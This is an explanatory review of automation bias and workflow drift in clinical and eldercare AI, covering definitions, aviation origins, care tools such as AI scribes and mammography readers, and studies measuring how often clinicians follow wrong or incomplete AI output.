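# Automation bias and workflow drift in clinical and eldercare AI

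## What automation bias is and which care tools invite it

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. Psychologists first described it in aviation. It matters in medicine and social care because doctors, nurses and care workers now act daily on software output such as a mark on a scan, a risk score, a drafted note or an alarm from a bedroom. Much of this output is right and useful, but some is wrong, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks it. When that person lets an error through, a patient can be harmed even though nobody intended it and the software worked as designed.

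A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to the yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, found the probable cause in his medical record, which contained a summary by Annie, an Anima Health AI tool that summarises incoming documents for general practices and suggests codes for them. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary omitted this and listed type 2 diabetes, chest pain, breathlessness and likely angina from coronary artery disease, along with drugs and doses he had never taken. It gave the source's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

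The practice required a human to review every document before filing it. According to an NHS representative, the staff member who reviewed this one spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries, and added that many elderly or less literate patients might never learn of the problem. This patient found out because a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day.

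### The terms and how they differ

The London reviewer saw the error, so overtrust in the machine did not cause that failure. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in an American patient-safety magazine, describes a clearer case of automation bias. A patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. At the ward's automated dispensing cabinet, the nurse noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record, but assumed the screen was correct. The patient took 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug, and by the next morning had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

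A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as the nurse did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that clash, assuming they are safe together because the prescribing software gave no warning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a formal definition of automation bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers both errors: people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they use the machine's signal as a shortcut instead of looking at the evidence.

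Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely because it is usually right. An example is a nurse who stops opening the medication record after months in which the cabinet was never wrong. The nurse in the earlier cabinet example made a different error, looking at both sources but weighing them badly. Either error could lead to the same wrong tablet, and an incident report will often not show which one occurred. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. Many wards meet all of these conditions every day.

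The goal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool more where it is likely to be right and less where it is likely to be wrong. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, graph a related idea, plotting the tool's actual trustworthiness against the user's perception of it. Trust is calibrated where the two match, too high where the user overestimates the tool, and too low where the user underestimates it. But a user can trust a tool the right amount on average and still rely on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a tool is right 90 times in 100, and a doctor who knows this follows its advice 90 times and rejects it ten times, choosing at random. On average, nine of those ten rejections discard correct advice and one prevents a mistake, so the doctor follows the tool's other nine mistakes. To do better, the doctor needs some sign of which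 cases are doubtful.

### From the cockpit to the ward

Mosier and her fellow psychologist Linda Skitka developed the concept in the 1990s through research on pilots and their cockpit aids. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never do this and would only have cut the power to idle. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which clinicians describe how carefully they check. Air traffic controllers made the corresponding omission error in a 2005 simulation. When a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft failed, considerably fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they did the work by hand.

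In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who work alongside the machine. A familiar form of disuse in hospitals is alert fatigue, in which staff respond less to alerts after many false or useless ones. Staff may both disuse and misuse the same software if they dismiss its alerts unread but still take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

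Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, tied both to attention. Complacency, they found, appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice does not eliminate it. On this account, people can miss a machine's error without being lazy, because their attention is on the tasks that seem to need it.

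Soon afterwards, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the evidence for medicine in *Automation bias*, which appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2012. They searched the literature of several fields and kept 74 of 13,821 papers. Most of the research showed that clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment suggestions) improved performance overall, but the reviewers complained that people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. The user's trust, confidence, cognitive style and experience of the task affected the bias, as did workload, complexity and shortage of time. Training and stressing the user's accountability reduced it, as did design features such as where the advice sat on the screen, whether it came with an updated confidence level, and whether the software offered information or a recommendation. All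 this evidence predates the present generation of AI tools, so these findings are best treated as hypotheses to test again.

### Why people defer to the machine

Checking takes effort, and people tend to make decisions in the way that takes the least effort. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that hospitals often adopt AI tools to reduce mental work, and that clinicians may achieve that reduction by reviewing the output less carefully.

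People also tend to assume that an automated aid's analysis is better than their own. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to write answers, summaries and notes, could make this worse because their prose is fluent whether or not the content is correct. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) presents this effect as a known mechanism, in which a coherent recommendation makes readers less likely to work out an alternative. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from the same month, calls the concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

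Shared responsibility may also contribute to automation bias. People put less effort into a task they share, and they seem to treat a machine as a partner. PSQH describes people mentally handing over both the task and the responsibility for it, which leaves them less vigilant than they would be alone. Adding a second person does not reliably prevent this, since pilots flying with another crew member also showed the bias. It is also unclear whether experience protects against it. People who are confident in their own judgement seem to rely less on the technology, but long familiarity with the technology can make people less likely to suspect that something is wrong.

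These explanations overlap with the attention explanation, and all of them probably apply on a busy ward, but they point to different remedies. If effort is the main cause, checking has to become easier. If users are deferring to the tool's authority, they need to see it fail now and then. Diffuse responsibility calls for a named person who answers for the result, and divided attention calls for fewer things to watch.

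### What each tool asks of its user

AHRQ describes clinicians shifting from making the decision to reviewing what an AI system has produced. How hard that review is depends largely on what the reviewer can compare the output with.

**Image readers** mark or classify suspected disease on X-rays, mammograms and other images. The clinician is supposed to judge each mark and read the rest of the image. Judging a mark is fairly easy because the evidence is directly under it. Reading the rest takes as long as it would without the software, and a "normal" result removes much of the motive to do it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest in that situation.

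**Risk alerts** warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a patient's deterioration or a dangerous drug combination. To check a sepsis alert, a clinician has to go to the bedside, look through recent results and judge whether the patient is developing sepsis, which may not show yet. The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value. If it is 10 per cent, nine in ten of these checks find nothing. The tool doesn't prompt staff to check a patient who triggers no alert.

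**LLM advisers** answer a clinician's question with a diagnosis or a plan. To check the answer properly, the clinician must reason through the case independently and then compare, but those who most want the answer are the least able to do this. Vaishya and Vaish note that an experienced surgeon can treat the output as a second opinion, while a trainee may adopt it as the framework for the whole case.

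**Ambient scribes** listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In a busy clinic, the clinician must check the draft mainly from memory. AHRQ also raises the concern that people remember less of what they did not write themselves. If so, using a scribe weakens the memory the clinician needs for the check. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), the researcher Maxim Topaz said a reviewer has to look for invented findings, such as a physical examination that never happened; omissions, such as chest pain the patient mentioned; drugs the patient has stopped that are listed as new prescriptions; and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker.

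Most scribe errors are harder to spot than a false address in "Health City". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* relays cases from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. In one, the note wrongly recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In another, the scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient heard that they had nerve damage when the test had found none. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reported on a woman who found that a medical letter falsely described her as having used drugs. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several accounts of patients who caught errors that staff had missed. The watchdog also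 considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

**Drafted messages** are replies to patients that an LLM writes and a clinician edits and sends. Each is short and quick to read, which is partly why errors are easy to overlook. Omitted advice, such as to go to hospital tonight if the pain spreads, is harder to notice than a wrong sentence because the clinician has to think what a complete reply would contain, and do so many times a day.

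**Fall and night-time sensors** in care homes and private homes use mats, cameras, radar or microphones to alert staff when a resident gets up, falls or calls out. The only real way to check a sensor is to walk to the room, and homes install sensors partly to spare staff that walk and avoid disturbing residents. Staff go and check when an alarm sounds, but they have no alert to review when a sensor misses something.

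The use of AI scribes is growing in British general practice. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found that 14 per cent used one, 39 per cent intended to start soon and 46 per cent had no plans to. In 2026 the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* put the share who said they had used one at about 40 per cent. That figure may include people who had since stopped, so the real growth is probably smaller than the two numbers suggest. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* reported that NHS England published a list of 19 registered suppliers in January 2026 and urged clinicians to take advantage of the technology. By August, The Next Web counted 27 products in use in England. Healthwatch England's April 2026 poll included 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year.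 Nearly 90 per cent of them were unaware of any scribe, either because there was none or because nobody had told them. These figures don't show how widely image readers, risk alerts or bedroom sensors are used, because hospitals and care homes buy those separately.

### How an error reaches the patient

A software error seldom hurts anyone unless people fail to catch it. When harm does occur, it usually follows a machine error, a failed check, a changed routine and a late escalation, in that order. Machine errors can become more common even when the software stays the same, through model drift, a change in a model's accuracy as patients, records or practice change. Workflow drift is a gradual, unplanned change in how staff use a tool, away from the procedure under which their organisation approved it. Each skipped check that does no visible damage makes the next one easier to skip, which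 sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. Long reliance on a tool may also lead to deskilling, the loss of unaided ability, which makes staff worse at checking when they do check.

Small changes in checking have large effects. Suppose an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes, 20 of which contain a serious error. Staff who catch 90% of these errors miss two. If a year of easy use makes them less careful and they catch only half, they miss ten, five times as many, even though the software's error rate hasn't changed.

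What happens next depends on escalation, which means passing a case from a machine or a junior worker to someone who can act on it. The London case was escalated within a day because a nurse asked a question and the patient could answer it. If a sensor in a care home misses a fall at night by a resident with dementia, it may take until the morning shift for anyone to ask, and by then the resident may have spent hours on the floor.

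## Following wrong advice

Commission errors are harder to count than they look. A researcher can give clinicians wrong advice from a machine and record how often their answers match it, but a match is weak evidence that the advice did harm. The advice does harm only when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and a doctor who agrees with a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone.

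### The switch rate

The switch rate measures that harm directly. Among cases where the advice is wrong and the clinician would have been right alone, it is the share that the clinician gets wrong after seeing the advice. Suppose software gives a doctor wrong answers about 40 photographs of moles, and the doctor would have got 30 of them right alone. If the doctor switches to the software's wrong answer in 12 of those 30, the switch rate is 40%.

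The same 12 errors are also 12% of all 100 photographs and 30% of the 40 with wrong advice. If the doctor also stayed wrong on the other ten, a researcher who saw only the final answers would count 22 errors in those 40 cases, or 55%. Two papers can therefore report very different rates of automation bias for identical behaviour.

To calculate a switch rate, researchers need to know what each clinician would have answered alone, and the simplest way to find out is to ask before showing the advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, 50 GPs diagnosed skin lesions and chose a management plan, then saw fictitious AI output and answered again. When the output was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct plans by 29. These are net falls, so they give only a minimum for the switch rate. At least 24%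 of the initially correct diagnoses became wrong. If 60% of the diagnoses were correct at first, the switch rate was at least 40%.

This method works less well for treatment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians in a simulated intensive care unit set doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. Some of those changes may have been improvements, so the figure measures influence, not harm. A switch rate would also be hard to calculate, because physicians with identical information chose widely different initial doses, and often there was no single right dose.

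Asking doctors for an answer before showing them the advice may also make them more likely to defend that answer. Much clinical software shows its recommendation before the doctor has decided, so these experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice in everyday use.

### Comparing right advice with wrong advice

Several prominent experiments did not measure what the clinicians would have done without the advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The category was correct for the first ten images, which gave them reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair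 Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the experiment.

| Readers | Number | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the first row is between right advice and wrong advice, and nobody read these mammograms without any advice. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap is due to wrong advice. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 50% alone, right advice raised their score by about 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 30. If they would have scored 25%, wrong advice lowered it by only five points, and most of the gap is help that right advice gave them on the other images. Both scores are plausible. According to Diagnostic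 Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced readers gave their own skill at this rating a median of two out of ten, and the AI's accuracy a nine.

Wrong advice probably hurt the very experienced readers. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, and one would expect them to get more than 45.5% right on their own. This is a guess, because the study had no unaided round to test it.

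*Augmentation or erosion?* raises two other limits: the AI was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The high error rate gave readers more errors to follow but also more chances to become suspicious, so it does not necessarily exaggerate their tendency to follow each error. A tool that is wrong once in 200 images would mislead readers less often overall, but they might be more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

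A trial of LLM advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, has the same gap. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to unmodified recommendations and planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases.

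Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). A doctor who chose the wrong disease could therefore still earn a good part of the points. Participants given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

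Two features of the design dilute these differences. First, the averages appear to cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points of the overall score. Second, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the planted errors could hardly have misled the rest.

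Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the better group's score includes whatever it gained from correct advice. As with the mammograms, part of the difference may come from the other group losing that help. The trial shows that doctors do worse with flawed LLM advice than with good LLM advice, even when they know how such systems fail and are free to ignore the advice. It does not report a switch rate or show that the doctors would have done better without the tool. It also does not show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it.

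### How far advice pulls an estimate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) first collected a baseline by having 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue without AI help. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative, which may lead to the wrong treatment. Two weeks later, the same people estimated the same images with an AI system's figure on the screen. The figures came from a working system, which made its own errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others.

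The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, participants switched from their own side of that threshold to the AI's. They corrected an error in 29 of these and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38. The researchers divided 38 by 560 to report an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% range they cite from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues.

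The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, most of which could never have become an error of this kind because the AI was right or the participant had been wrong alone. A switch rate would count only the cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had been right alone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line in 140 of the 560, and participants had been right alone in 100 of those, the switch rate would be 38%. The 7% measures how much damage this tool did on these images, and it would fall if the tool improved. The switch rate measures how people respond once the tool is wrong, and a better tool might leave it unchanged or even raise it.

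Because the participants gave percentages, the researchers could also measure anchoring, the drift of people's estimates towards a number they have seen. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist's final answer is 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

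Using a statistical model based on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 in their final estimates and their own first figure 0.55. This is not obviously irrational, since meeting halfway is sensible when two equally good and independent judges disagree. A better test of calibrated reliance is whether people give bad advice less weight. Participants did so to a considerable degree, giving the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away.

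A weight of 0.30 is still enough to cause errors. A pathologist who would have said 20%, but compromises by moving three-tenths of the way towards the machine's wrong figure of 40%, ends up at 26%, on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The same weight moves an initial estimate of 5% to 15.5%, which does not cross the threshold and so is not counted as a reversal. Measuring automation bias by reversals and anchoring by weights therefore gives different results for the same influence, and a low count of reversals does not mean that people are ignoring bad advice.

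The experiment had no control in which pathologists estimated the same images twice without the AI. Estimates of this kind vary from one sitting to the next, so some of the 38 spoiled answers might have become wrong anyway. The weights may also overstate the AI's influence. A careful second estimate and a decent AI's estimate both tend to lie near the truth, so they will agree to some extent even if the pathologist never looks at the AI's estimate. A second unaided round would show how much of the apparent influence is real.

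### When outcomes contradict the machine

None of these experiments showed participants how their patients fared. In practice, doctors often see whether a patient recovers, which should eventually expose a faulty tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Both groups responded identically, so the classification was worthless.

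In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. This difference of 50 percentage points made 50 the correct effectiveness rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, for both the "high" and "low" patients. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

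The second rating is almost exactly right, so the label misled the physicians mainly about the "high" patients. But they had already withheld a useful drug from many of the "low" ones. At these dosing rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover and about 14 of the 30 "low" ones, so a meaningless label led to about five fewer recoveries in each physician's second group.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

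The dosing figures help explain why the evidence did not correct the physicians. To discover that the drug was useless, a physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But a physician who followed the labels at the average rate left only six or seven "high" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison. The same physician saw about 16 "high" patients take the drug and recover, against about eight "low" patients. Anybody who counts successes instead of comparing rates will conclude that the drug works and that it works better in the "high" group. Physicians who gave more doses did tend to rate the drug more highly, so acting on wrong advice can produce experience that seems to confirm it.

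The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories to consult and did not know whether anybody had validated the AI. Medical training also teaches doctors to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason to doubt it. This may well excuse the doses, but it is a weaker excuse for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. Vinas and colleagues make the same point, though they also warn that such an artificial task may not predict behaviour in a clinic. The study had no group without labels, so we cannot know how well physicians would have judged the drug on the evidence alone.

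### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the interpretation of the trial by Qazi and colleagues, arguing that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. Doctors would presumably also do worse with a mistaken laboratory report or a senior colleague's mistaken opinion than with a correct one. Both groups in the trial had the same adviser, and only the accuracy of the advice differed. Blaming automation would require evidence that doctors resist the same errors better when a person makes them.

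The experiments on mammograms, tumour cells and the invented drug do not show this either. An earlier version of the drug experiment even favours the objection. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues gave the task to anonymous internet users and found the same pattern, although they explicitly attributed the classification to an AI only in the later version.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared how physicians respond to advice labelled as coming from AI and advice labelled as coming from a human. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays using a short case description and a piece of advice, which was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came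 from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no statistically significant difference to either group's diagnoses, although the radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed an AI had produced it.

This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it does not prove that the source is irrelevant. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, and the result for the non-radiologists (p = 0.08) is compatible with a modest difference. The participants also saw only eight cases each. Complacency is most likely to develop over months of work with a tool that is nearly always right, and a label on a web page cannot reproduce that experience.

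Rosbach and colleagues, however, suggest that people may value advice from algorithms more than advice from other people. They note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, while the pathologists in their study moved about halfway towards the AI's. GPs in an earlier study of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's. But these figures come from different people doing different tasks with advice of varying quality, so the direct comparison by Gaube and colleagues is better evidence.

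The term "automation bias" is still useful as a description of what people do, because its definition does not require them to treat a machine differently from a colleague. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that doctors defer to advice because it comes from a machine. An investigator who finds that a doctor followed a wrong recommendation should not assume that blind faith in technology was the reason, and a remedy that addresses only such faith may miss the cause.

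Software can still make an ordinary human weakness more harmful. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and the two can then discuss it. Software may give its answer first, which may lead the doctor to look mainly for signs that fit, and it usually doesn't allow discussion. It may also repeat the same mistake to every doctor in a hospital. Clinicians can also miss cancers that an AI did not flag, an influence with no close equivalent in a colleague's spoken opinion.

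### Experience, confidence and difficulty

Experienced clinicians generally make fewer errors after wrong advice, but how much their experience protects them is uncertain. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers got 45.5% right with wrong advice and inexperienced readers 19.8%. This could mean that experience makes people resist the advice, or only that experienced readers know more of the answers. If the two groups would have scored 80% and 40% without advice, for example, they would have switched from right to wrong answers at similar rates, about 43% and 50%, ignoring any wrong answers that became right. The raw scores are also imprecise because there were only five very experienced readers.

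When the supposed AI suggested a higher BI-RADS category than the true one, Dratsch and colleagues measured a mean bias of 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced readers and 1.2 among very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers were more easily led to overstate the danger, though this comparison also lacks a round in which readers worked without AI suggestions.

The pathology experiment avoids part of this problem because it measured how far each participant moved from their own first answer. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four experience bands, from under five years to over 15. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance averaged 0.51 and fell by about 0.06 with each higher band, or 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. Experience therefore gave limited protection, and people who rely less on the AI may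 also ignore it when it is right.

Each physician who read the chest X-rays received two pieces of inaccurate advice. Among the non-radiologists, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Another 17% of the non-radiologists and 28% of the radiologists rejected the advice both times. With only two cases per person, these figures are a rough guide to individuals. Specialist training makes these errors less likely but does not prevent them, and some of the doctors who made them had high overall scores.

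Medical knowledge seems to help doctors because they can compare the machine's answer with their own. Physicians did not have this advantage with the invented disease, and they showed the same pattern as the internet users. A senior doctor who works outside their specialty, or with a new treatment, may therefore have little more protection against wrong advice than a novice.

Pathologists who were more confident when they worked alone relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident when they could see the AI's figure relied on it more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, likewise found that more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

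Low confidence in the final answer is a less dependable warning. Physicians in the chest X-ray experiment were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong, and the scoping review found that incorrect advice usually lowered confidence. But among the GPs who assessed skin lesions, wrong advice raised confidence by 5.7 points and lowered accuracy. Correct advice raised their confidence by 12.7 points on everyday cases but only 1.5 on another set, so these GPs could not have used rising confidence to tell good advice from bad.

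Clinicians' general opinions of AI predict even less. The radiologists who gave poor ratings to advice they were told came from AI were no better at resisting it. In the first drug experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of the system's reliability had a significant effect on how they gave the drug. A hospital that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of AI therefore has little reason to expect them to catch errors.

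Difficulty matters too, but wrong advice doesn't always do the most damage on the hardest cases. Gaube and colleagues found that participants did fairly well on one X-ray whatever the advice, and poorly on another even when the advice was accurate. The accuracy of the advice made a large difference on two X-rays that tested known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. Doctors can find disease there if they remember to look, and wrong advice gives them a reason not to. A case that almost nobody solves alone adds little to the switch rate, because few doctors have a right answer to switch from.

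Time pressure makes checking harder even when the case stays the same. The pathologists made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown, which raised their average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. They reversed a right answer 19 times in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But the reversals made under time pressure took them further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19. This difference is tentative because there were only 19 reversals in each condition, and a countdown on a screen does not closely reproduce the pressure of a day with too many samples to read.

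## Missed findings and unchecked drafts

When an AI tool fails to mark a tumour on a mammogram, or drafts a fluent note that leaves out the patient's weight loss, the clinician has no wrong advice to disagree with. To catch either error, the clinician has to look for a problem when nothing suggests there is one.

### Cancers the software did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same mammograms again with Lunit, a commercial AI system that marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

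The median reader therefore found ten of the 14 cancers alone and five or six with the AI. The first round provides the unaided baseline that the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked, which allows a rough estimate of the switch rate. A net loss of four or five cancers out of ten implies a rate of about 45% or more, although group medians are an imperfect guide to individual readers.

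False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case in which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on that mammogram when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, readers treated a weak warning much like no warning, which helped the healthy women but harmed the women with cancer.

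The order of the readings could also explain the result. Every reader worked without the AI first, so readers may have been less inclined to recall women for further tests in the second round, whatever the AI showed.

### What eye movements add

The gaze data provide some evidence against that explanation. Eye trackers record fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. But *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding no change in gaze where the AI was right. A general loss of effort in the second round should have changed readers' gaze in those cases too.

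Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, but the difference is small and amounts to about 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. One fewer fixation seems unlikely to explain the loss of almost half the cancers that the median reader had found alone. Some readers probably looked at the tumour, were unsure about it, and took the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. A fixation rate for the whole reading can't show how often this happened.

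Looking at less of the image can do harm when the cancer is outside the area the AI marked, but it can help when the marks are right. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion area instead of 4.4. Their accuracy improved from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

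The net effect depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many such cases in their test, so the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%). In ordinary screening, both cancers and misses are much rarer. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a large Swedish trial in which standard reading detected five cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, 10,000 women would have 50 detectable cancers. If the AI missed five of them, and a reader's sensitivity on those five fell from 71% to 39%, the reader would miss one or two more cancers. The AI may well help to find more than that.

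Frequent AI errors in this study do not necessarily exaggerate how readers respond to each one, and the same is true of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. People may search harder in a test full of cancers than they do at work, and the readers in this study may have had too little experience with AI to become complacent.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch wrong or missing advice in LLM-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the doctors could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One had a typo in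 a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in.

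Nearly all the doctors (19) found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, and that a plausible answer may have kept them from considering other diagnoses.

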